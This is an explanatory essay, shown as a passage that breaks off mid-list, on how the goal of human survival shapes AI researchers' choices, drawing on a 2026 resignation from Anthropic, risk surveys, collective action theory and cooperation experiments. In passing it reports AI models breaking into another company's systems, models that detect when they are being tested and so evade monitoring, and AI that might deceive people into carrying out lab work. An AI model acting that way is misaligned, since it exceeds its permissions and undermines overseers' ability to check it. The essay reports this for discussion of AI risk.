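# Whether shared long-term goals such as species survival can steer individual decisions in AI development

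## How a shared goal is supposed to reach a personal decision

A shared long-term goal is an outcome that nearly everyone in a group wants, that no member can secure alone, and whose benefits lie largely in the future. Human survival is the clearest example. People can want such an outcome without working towards it, and economists, psychologists and philosophers have spent decades studying this gap. It now has practical importance in artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the people who build the most advanced systems say those systems could cause human extinction, and most of them continue to build them.

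In September 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stated much the same belief about the danger of AI, but one resigned and the other stayed. Jacob Coxon, who resigned, had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. Both are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time. On September 8 he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in TheWrap, 2026). Samuel Marks, who stayed, leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems whose output people cannot easily check. He replied in a thread, writing in a personal capacity, and agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause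 human extinction or something about as bad, perhaps within a few years.

### What each man gave as his reason

Coxon mainly fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes this as hypothetical, and Coxon does not claim that today's models threaten civilisation. He told AFP, in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), that the process could squeeze decades of AI research into months and produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027 if people do not understand the AI doing the work.

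Coxon also rejected his former colleagues' reason for continuing their work. People at Anthropic understand the stakes, he wrote, but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". In the thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he called this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from inside a private company. He argued that rushing to solve alignment (getting an AI system to behave as people intend) would make sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that there was no better option. He thought there might be one. In July OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Coxon believed that scares of this kind had made an agreement on pace between American companies more feasible. He was more pessimistic about preventing a global race, which he thought might take a sacrifice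 as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon's complaint about Anthropic is narrower than the phrase about gambling suggests. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, relays a WIRED interview in which he called the company "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said he did not think it was currently cutting corners on safety. But he expects it to, because a company under pressure to race has to skip steps, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He added that the models are becoming harder to monitor because they can now detect when someone is testing them. These remarks are somewhat at odds with his public statement that neither company is acting responsibly. He probably considers taking part in the race irresponsible, however careful the company is.

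Marks did not defend the race either. He said the companies persist partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise abuse the technology or build it less safely. According to him, developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no method that reliably aligns them. Insofar as there is a plan, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their own successors. He added that many staff badly want to slow down, and that he had signed an open letter to that end, *Pacing the Frontier*. He stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research there "will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes".

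Coxon and Marks shared a belief and made different decisions, but they also did different work, so comparing them is not a clean natural experiment. Coxon's job made models more capable ("Jacob is building the brain", a former colleague says in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*), while Marks's job, if it goes well, makes them safer. Both could be following the same rule, which is to stop work that raises the danger and continue work that lowers it.

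Comparing Coxon with his younger self is more useful. He had read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and the book helped to fix in his mind the idea of AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Later a friend tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He told the Hindustan Times that he had worried about machines that would outstrip people but assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. He had this fear years before he resigned, so the change seems to have been in how close he thought the danger was and whether he expected anyone else to step in. This relies on his own later account, and people tidy up their reasons in hindsight.

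### Five conditions between the goal and the act

For the survival of humanity to change what somebody does, five things have to hold.

1. The person holds the goal, and so would count the end of humanity as a loss over and above their own death.
2. The goal moves the person strongly enough to compete with salary, curiosity, ambition and loyalty to colleagues.
3. The person can bear what acting on it costs.
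4. The person believes that the act will make a difference.
5. The person can expect enough others to act too.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Coxon describes a different failure at each of his two employers. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so they have the goal but it does not motivate them much. At Anthropic, the goal motivates people a good deal, but they lack confidence in anyone else. If he is right, a frank briefing on the risks might change minds at OpenAI but could make matters worse at Anthropic, where the danger is the argument for getting to the technology first.

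Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares at once but hesitated over his OpenAI shares, with no sign that his view of the danger had softened in between. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and Axios reports that he left after four. He kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on November 9 he called those shares "blood money" and explained that he liked money. A few days later, after some public ridicule, he pledged their whole value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard. Anthropic went public later that month, and most of his former colleagues there became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

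The forfeited shares are also evidence about whether the stated belief is sincere. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the objection that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour the incumbents. That is a reasonable suspicion about a company, but it fits poorly with a researcher who had just given up his shares. It fits somewhat better with one who still held shares in a competitor.

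Believing that an act matters is closely tied to expecting others to act, though more so for some acts than others. A useful result in safety research keeps some of its value even if every company carries on as before, so Marks can justify his choice without many allies. A resignation removes only one person from a large staff, so most of any good it does has to come through other people. That may be why Coxon ended his thread by urging researchers at the companies to demand different conditions instead of putting their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

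### Olson and the street lights

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group does not necessarily act on an interest its members share. People had commonly assumed that groups act on shared interests much as a single person acts on a personal one.

Suppose fifty households on a private road pay for their own street lighting. A week of light costs $40 and is worth $2 to each household, so every $40 spent yields $100 of benefit in total. Economists call the light a public good because it shines on everyone whether or not they paid, and one household's use leaves no less for the others. If every household pays for one week, each spends $40 and gets $100 worth of light. But a household that doesn't pay saves $40 and loses only the $2 of light that its own week would have brought it, so it comes out $38 ahead whatever its neighbours do. Enjoying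 a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. If all fifty households reason this way, the road stays dark and each is $60 worse off than if all had paid.

A collective action problem is a situation in which each person does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if everyone contributed. AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* makes the broader point that agents who act rationally in their own interest can together produce an outcome that none of them wants. This can happen without anyone being ignorant or malicious.

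Olson allowed for exceptions in small groups, where each member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying, and one member may even gain enough to pay for everything. If a shop on the corner gained $60 a week from the lamps, the shopkeeper would pay for them alone and the other forty-nine would benefit without paying. Larger groups need compulsion, as with taxes, or what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards only for contributors, such as a trade union's cheap insurance for its members, or penalties only for non-contributors.

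Extinction stretches this argument in an odd direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one researcher's resignation would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million, and that the researcher would pay $10 to escape a one-in-a-million chance of dying. To a purely selfish researcher, then, the resignation is worth $10. Value the lives of eight billion other people in the same way and it is worth $80 billion. In general the act is worth its cost when

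p × v × (1 + wN) > c

where p is the fall in the probability of extinction that the act brings about, v is the value the person sets on their own life ($10 million in this example), N is the number of other people, w is the weight the person gives to a stranger's life relative to their own, and c is the cost of acting. With a cost of $1 million, the researcher should resign if w is above roughly one part in 80,000. Almost anyone who has given blood clears that bar. And the sum leaves out future generations.

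Olson would not have accepted the calculation. In his view, even a selfless member of a large group has no reason to contribute when nobody could perceive the difference the contribution makes. The reply is that a very small chance of saving everyone is still worth having, which holds if p really is one in a million. But nobody can measure p. It is close to zero if another researcher takes over the same work the next morning, and it may be negative if the person who leaves was making the models safer. So selfishness alone is a weak explanation of why researchers who fear extinction stay. They either think their own influence is negligible, think they do more good inside, or, like many people, don't make decisions by multiplying small probabilities by billions of lives.

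### Employees, executives and users

How large p is depends a good deal on who is choosing.

No employee below the top of an AI company can decide when the next training run starts. Individuals can join, decline to join, ask for different work, sign a letter, speak in public or leave, and people worried about the same risk have done most of these. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied the risks of advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

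Executives set the pace of training, delay or release models, choose customers, buy computing power, and make or withdraw promises to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through two rival lists of such choices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the company's delay of its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to firms based in China. His critic Nathan Calvin cited deals for $500 billion of computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own. In Olson's terms, the head of a leading company is more like the shopkeeper than the household, because one decision can shift the outcome noticeably. But that decision also costs more, and part of the cost falls on investors and staff. Some executives deny that they have to choose between safety and capability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher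 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that the two need not conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at following their users' intentions most of the time.

A user can subscribe, cancel, switch to another product or do without, and each choice changes a company's revenue only slightly. As citizens, users can also vote, protest and write to their representatives. Coxon's thread addressed researchers at the companies, and Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. When AFP asked him in November what people should do, he advised ordinary users to keep using their chatbots, which he considers useful, and said that only political action would slow the companies down. On that view, voting might achieve more than cancelling a subscription, which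 achieves very little, but voting is also a collective action problem.

### Far off for the species, close for the person

Species survival is a long-term goal because most of the people who would benefit are not yet born. Such goals are easy to neglect because they require sacrifices now for the benefit of strangers. But someone who expects the danger within ten years has a more immediate interest. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and also stayed, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That outcome would include his own death and the deaths of everyone he knows. Coxon, who is 27, asked researchers to picture what the next few years would feel like and did not mention distant descendants.

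The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* cautions that a figure like Hubinger's is a personal estimate, not a measurement; many serious researchers put the risk far lower, and some put it at effectively zero. For them, the survival of humanity may remain a distant goal, or one that AI does not affect.

People who expect danger soon don't have to care about the unborn to want it prevented, but Olson's obstacle remains. The household that gains $38 by keeping its money would gain the same $38 if the light were due to come on tonight. Similarly, a nearer danger gives a researcher more reason to want somebody to act, but it doesn't increase the small effect of any single resignation.

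A short horizon can also make a personal goal conflict with the shared one. Gonzales reports that Coxon remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine. To get those advances sooner, a researcher who is ill or has a sick parent might accept a risk that they would never choose for people born in 2100.

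## Who wants the species to survive, and how much it moves them

Almost anyone would say that humanity ought to survive, so researchers rarely ask about that and instead ask AI developers how likely extinction is. The answers don't measure how much developers care, since someone who puts the risk at 10% might worry less than someone who puts it at 0.1%. But they do show how many developers think their work bears on human survival at all.

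### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had contacted by mistake.

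In one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The experts' answers varied widely around the median of 10%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reexamined the 1,321 answers from the 2023 survey and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, their median was also 10%, but the middle 90% ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

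Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. Even if everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was below 10%, the roughly 760 people who put it at 10% or more would make up about 4% of those AI Impacts contacted. The real share is probably well above that minimum, but nobody knows by how much. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts complains that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust those methods are.

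The survey's sample probably contains too few people from frontier AI companies, which now publish less at these venues, so it may understate the worry among those who build the most advanced systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics doubted explosive growth in AI capabilities more than the company researchers did. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who stayed, wrote in the thread TheWrap quotes that within the companies, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

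Individual estimates run higher than the median, but the people who volunteer them are not a random sample. Evan Hubinger, who put the risk above 10% within a decade, added that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from recursive self-improvement. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of three AI companies. In these, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind,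 compared it to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade recruited through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

Many ordinary Americans are worried too, though the number depends on the question's wording. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a YouGov poll a year earlier, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

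### Those who think the risk is small

The lowest estimates of extinction risk from AI come from people with a record of accurate forecasting. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute paired specialists with superforecasters, generalists who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters put the risk by 2030 at 0.0001%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Their median estimate for the risk by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists.

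These forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the same forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. On average, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. The specialists did only a little better, at 8.6%. The forecasters could still be right about whether AI will kill everyone, but this error should somewhat reduce confidence in their estimates.

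Other critics reject the numbers altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the prediction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she compares such claims to religious arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, examine the ways to estimate a probability in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can use records of past car crashes and engineers can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from physics, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is too weak to justify costly policy.

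Their argument is convincing about a number like 10%, but it applies just as well to 0.0001%, so it cannot show that the risk is small. Parts of the story can be tested, such as whether AI agents break out of the limits people set for them, or whether AI research done by AI speeds up.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could carry out the physical steps of building a lethal virus. He told Scripps News that the process depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece makes the whole thing fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied that a clever enough system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Xing's point makes extinction by today's systems look unlikely, but it has less force against a system that can hire people,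 persuade them and wait.

Critics also suspect that the warnings are self-serving. According to Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, they think AI leaders hope for higher valuations and friendly regulation, and want to look like the best stewards of the technology. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged the suspicion in her Palisade interview by pointing out that the company pays her, though pay could also bias staff towards thinking the risk is small. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of AI Impacts' 2023 survey question and relays the view that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

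### Those who would accept a successor

A few people in the field believe AI may replace humanity and do not think this would necessarily be bad. The best known is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, which trains systems through reward. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. He explained his reasoning in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton invites people to regard these agents as their offspring and take some pride in them.

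The four steps show at most that succession is likely. To welcome it, one also has to believe that what matters about humanity could continue without humans. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, tries to specify when it could. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value. That condition is strict, since nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness. Faggella concludes that companies racing one another are unlikely to produce a worthy successor, and favours international coordination.

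So people who accept succession in principle can still disagree about what to do now. Sutton's version gives a researcher little reason to slow down, but Faggella's gives about as much reason as ordinary fear of extinction does, because he would also consider an unworthy successor a disaster. The more serious objection to succession is that eight billion people have not agreed to be replaced. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI developers hold such views. For those who do, the first of the five conditions fails, because they may not count the end of humanity as a loss.

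### Why evolution did not supply the wish

In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards came close to claiming that evolution gave animals a drive to preserve their species. He argued that red grouse and many other species hold back from breeding when their numbers threaten to outrun their food, because groups that practise restraint outlast groups that don't. It would be natural to suppose that evolution gave people such a drive too, as it gave them a fear of heights.

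The American biologist George C. Williams explained in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) what was wrong with the idea that animals limit their breeding for the good of the group. If every pair in a flock lays two eggs but could raise four chicks, a pair with an inherited tendency to lay four will leave twice as many offspring, and these will inherit the tendency. After some generations hardly any two-egg birds remain, even if the flock then runs out of food and starves. Selection between individuals usually outweighs selection between groups because individuals are born and die much faster than groups form and die out.

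Some biologists have since defended a larger role for selection between groups, which may have favoured loyalty to one's own tribe among humans. That doesn't produce loyalty to the species, because selection needs many competing units and there has been no population of separate humanities competing with one another. Natural selection did favour attachment to children, relatives and allies. People who care about humanity as a whole have extended that attachment through argument, religion, fiction or habit. They can feel this wider attachment strongly, but we can't assume that everyone has it.

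### When people judge extinction uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a test of how much the species matters beyond its individual members. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because only the second war eliminates all the generations that could have followed.

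Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber ran the test in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. They gave each of about 1,250 British adults one of five versions. Participants ranked three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80%, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether the step from none to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. They counted anyone who chose the second step as finding extinction uniquely bad.

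| Version | What participants considered | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% |
| Animals | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% |
| Sterilisation | 80% or 100% of people can no longer have children, but nobody dies | 47% |
| Long-term prompt | As in the control, with a reminder that humanity recovers from the first catastrophe and never from the second | 50% |
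| Utopia | As in the control, but survivors go on to a future far better than the present | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people, and the other versions of the question suggest why. When the species is zebras, or when nobody dies, people are less preoccupied with mass death and can more easily consider the loss of the species itself. Adding a sentence about the long term more than doubles the share who find extinction uniquely bad, and promising a splendid future more than triples it. The control group therefore seem to have neglected the future more than they rejected it, although half of those who got the reminder still did not find extinction uniquely bad.

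Most respondents in the same paper said that people ought to prevent human extinction, so the 23% does not show indifference. They thought extinction terrible mainly because of the deaths, and for someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years, the deaths are reason enough to prevent it. The missing concern for the species itself matters more when AI threatens humanity slowly and without violence, for example through falling birth rates or a gradual loss of control.

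Leaders of AI companies often describe a future without disease or poverty. Given the utopia result, this should make their staff more anxious to avoid extinction, but the prospect also gives them a reason to quickly build the technology that is supposed to deliver that future.

### Why later and larger losses weigh less

AI Impacts' survey contains a hint that researchers worry less about existential risk from AI than their own estimates warrant. Half of them gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. When they rated scenarios for the next thirty years, only 46% found powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern, while 83% said so of AI that makes false information easier to spread. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom 3% named existential risk as their main worry in an open question. Some of the gap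 is reasonable, since deepfakes already exist and some respondents may expect the worst only after thirty years, but a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment should still outrank nearly any other concern on such a list.

Delay is one likely cause. Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney asked some 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives later (*Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, 1994). For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years. These answers imply that the median respondent discounted future lives at about 7% a year over 25 years and just under 4% a year over 100 years. At a steady 4% or so, one life now would outweigh more than 100 million lives five centuries from now.

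People may value future lives more than Cropper's survey implies. Some of her respondents were optimistic about technology and expected later generations to find other ways to save those lives. The psychologist Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that the apparent discount rate depends heavily on how the question is asked, and that some versions produce hardly any discounting. Still, most real decisions resemble Cropper's choice between a benefit now and a benefit later. The difficulty grows when a whole group has to give something up now for a later benefit.

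People also seem to value saving a given number of lives less when more lives are at risk. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and two colleagues asked participants how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant (*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, 1997). The median answer was 9,000 when the disease in question threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants therefore required about eleven times as many lives saved for the same grant. They seem to have responded to the share of threatened lives that the institute would save.

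Even a moderate form of this insensitivity undoes the earlier calculation about resigning. There, a researcher could lower the probability of extinction by one in a million at a cost of $1 million, and resignation was worthwhile for anyone who gave a stranger's life more than one part in 80,000 of the weight of their own. That assumed that eight billion deaths feel eight billion times as bad as one. Suppose instead that the felt badness grows with the square root of the number, so that a hundred deaths feel ten times as bad as one. Eight billion then counts as about 89,000, and the condition becomes

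$10 × (1 + 89,000w) > $1 million

which holds only if w is greater than about 1.1. The researcher would have to value a stranger's life above their own. Somebody could be entirely unselfish, believe the risk is real, and still not feel enough to leave.

Slovic has gone further and argued that concern can fall as numbers rise. With Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, he gave participants $5 and asked for donations to relieve hunger in Africa (*Sympathy and Callousness*, 2007). Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave only $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have reduced sympathy for Rokia.

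Later studies have weakened the case for that result. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 estimates of the advantage of a single identified victim and found a correlation of just 0.05 between presenting such a victim and giving. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about a thousand people in 2023, they did not find the effect. There is stronger evidence that concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims than that it shrinks as the number rises.

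### People who do care about the far future

Some evidence, though, suggests that thinking about future generations can change what people do. Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber asked about 300 Americans how they wanted future generations to remember them, and had half of them write a short essay on the question first (*How Will I Be Remembered?*, 2015). Participants could then give any part of a $10 bonus to an environmental charity. The essay writers gave roughly a dollar more and reported stronger beliefs about climate change and firmer intentions to act on it. A legacy gives people a personal stake in the time after their death, which partly offsets their tendency to give the future less weight.

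Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested a related exercise in a far larger study, which compared eleven brief interventions on climate change among 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). Participants in one intervention wrote a letter for a child they knew to read decades later. This raised policy support more than any other intervention, but only by 2.6%. None of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting real trees, and several made them do less. The study was not an exact replication, since a letter to a child differs from an essay on one's reputation, but it makes the extra dollar in the smaller study look fragile.

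A wish for a legacy does not necessarily favour caution, either. The person who builds the first superintelligence could reasonably expect to be remembered for it, as long as people survive.

Experiments of this kind try to raise concern in average people. In *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike* (2024), Stylianos Syropoulos, Kyle Fiore Law and Liane Young instead studied people who already strongly endorse longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. These people extended more moral concern than others did to both those not yet born and strangers alive today. That weakens the common charge that longtermists care about posterity at the expense of the living. However, the evidence consists mainly of what people report about their own attitudes, and it can't show whether the belief produced the wider concern or the reverse.

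People who see extinction as uniquely bad matter more here than their numbers suggest, because they seek out work on existential risk. When Schubert and his colleagues surveyed a small group already committed to reducing that risk, a large majority found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. Average figures from the public may therefore be a poor guide to the views of the safety team at an AI company.

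### From concern to behaviour

Strong concern does not reliably turn into action. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), a meta-analysis by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, covers 47 experiments that strengthened people's intention to do something, such as exercise or use a condom, and then checked what they did. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

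These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than surveys that only correlate attitudes with conduct. But they may overstate the effect of intentions on behaviour, because most of the acts were private and well within the person's control. Webb and Sheeran found that a change of intention had less effect where people lacked control over the behaviour and where others might react to it. A researcher who considers slowing down a training run has little control over it, and would have to do it in front of colleagues.

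Wanting someone else to act is much easier than acting oneself. In September 2026, eight in ten American adults said the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly gave developers and governments the greatest responsibility for dealing with AI's risks, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to them. Developers disagree about what that responsibility requires. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of researchers said a slower global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% said a faster one would.

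## Experiments on paying now to prevent a shared loss

Economists and biologists study what people will pay to prevent a shared disaster by having groups play games for real money. Each group has to give up money now or risk a loss that hits every member, so the outcome for each player also depends on what the others pay. Surveys can't show what people will pay in that situation. Most of the researchers had climate change in mind, but their players face much the same choice as AI developers who fear extinction.

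### Risk and delay

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each level of risk. When the risk of loss was 90%, five groups reached the target and the other five only just missed it. At 50%, one group succeeded, and at 10% none did.

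Some of these failures were sensible. A player who pays a fair share of €20 has €20 left. If nobody pays, each player has €40 at stake and keeps an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So a group facing a 10% risk did better by ignoring the target. At 90% risk, reaching the target was worth five times as much as doing nothing, yet half the groups still missed it. A player who holds back a little can hope that the others will make up the difference, but if several players do so, the group falls short.

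The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' survey also put the risk at 10%, but caution about AI may still be worthwhile at those odds. In the game, preventing the loss cost half of what a player stood to lose, and few people would value their lives at only twice what they would give up by slowing their careers. The more useful comparison is that Milinski's players all knew the same probability, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, so two colleagues looking at the same training run may disagree about whether there is any danger to prevent.

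In *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (2013), Jennifer Jacquet and five colleagues, including Milinski, kept the six players, the €40 and the €120 target but varied who received the reward and when. If a group reached the target, then depending on the condition, each player received a further €45 the next day, each received it seven weeks later, or the researchers spent the money on planting oak trees, which would help the climate decades later. None of the 11 groups that played for oaks reached the target, though one raised €116. The seven-week delay reduced cooperation much less.

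In the oak version, the benefit both comes later and goes to other people, so the result can't separate impatience from selfishness. A player who pays €20 towards oaks is giving the money away, whereas paying it towards a €45 bonus makes a profit. Which version is the better comparison for AI depends on when someone expects the danger. Someone who fears extinction within a decade, as Evan Hubinger does, is more like the players who waited seven weeks, while someone who fears that humanity will gradually lose control over a century is more like the players who paid for oaks.

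There are two suggestions for making the oaks more attractive. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, that appealing to players' wish to leave something behind reduced their neglect of later generations. Jochem Marotzke, who worked on the oak experiment, argues in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that protection works only if those who make the effort also get a short-term material benefit, for instance by exporting climate-friendly technology. The equivalent in AI would be safety research that also makes a product sell better. Companies have good reason to do that research anyway, so Marotzke's suggestion doesn't help with precautions that only cost money.

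### Why an uncertain threshold brings back free riding

In Milinski's and Jacquet's experiments, players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to avoid the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten and gave each student 20 poker chips to contribute or keep. Ten of the chips were worth €0.10 each to a player who kept them, and the other ten were worth €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. Unless the group contributed 150 chips, every member lost €15. Each student also received a separate €20 allowance so that nobody could lose their own money.

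Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding. In some versions, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the threshold, or both after the players had contributed.

| Loss per player | Chips needed | Average target proposed | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
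| €10 to €20 | 150 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| €15 | 100 to 200 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't reduce cooperation, since even a €10 loss was more than a fair share cost, but uncertainty about the threshold severely damaged it. To see why, suppose first that the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each. A player who also gives 15 pays €6 and avoids losing €15. Giving 14 instead would save €1 but bring on the whole loss. If the others give nothing, however, one player can't reach 150 alone and does best to give nothing too. This is an assurance game, in which each player does best to cooperate if the others do and to hold back if they don't, so the outcome depends on trust. Talking beforehand helps to create that trust, and 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged.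 In each of the two groups that failed, a single person had broken a pledge.

With an uncertain threshold, the reasoning goes differently.

1. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it, and with the €0.05 that every chip pays, the total is €0.20.
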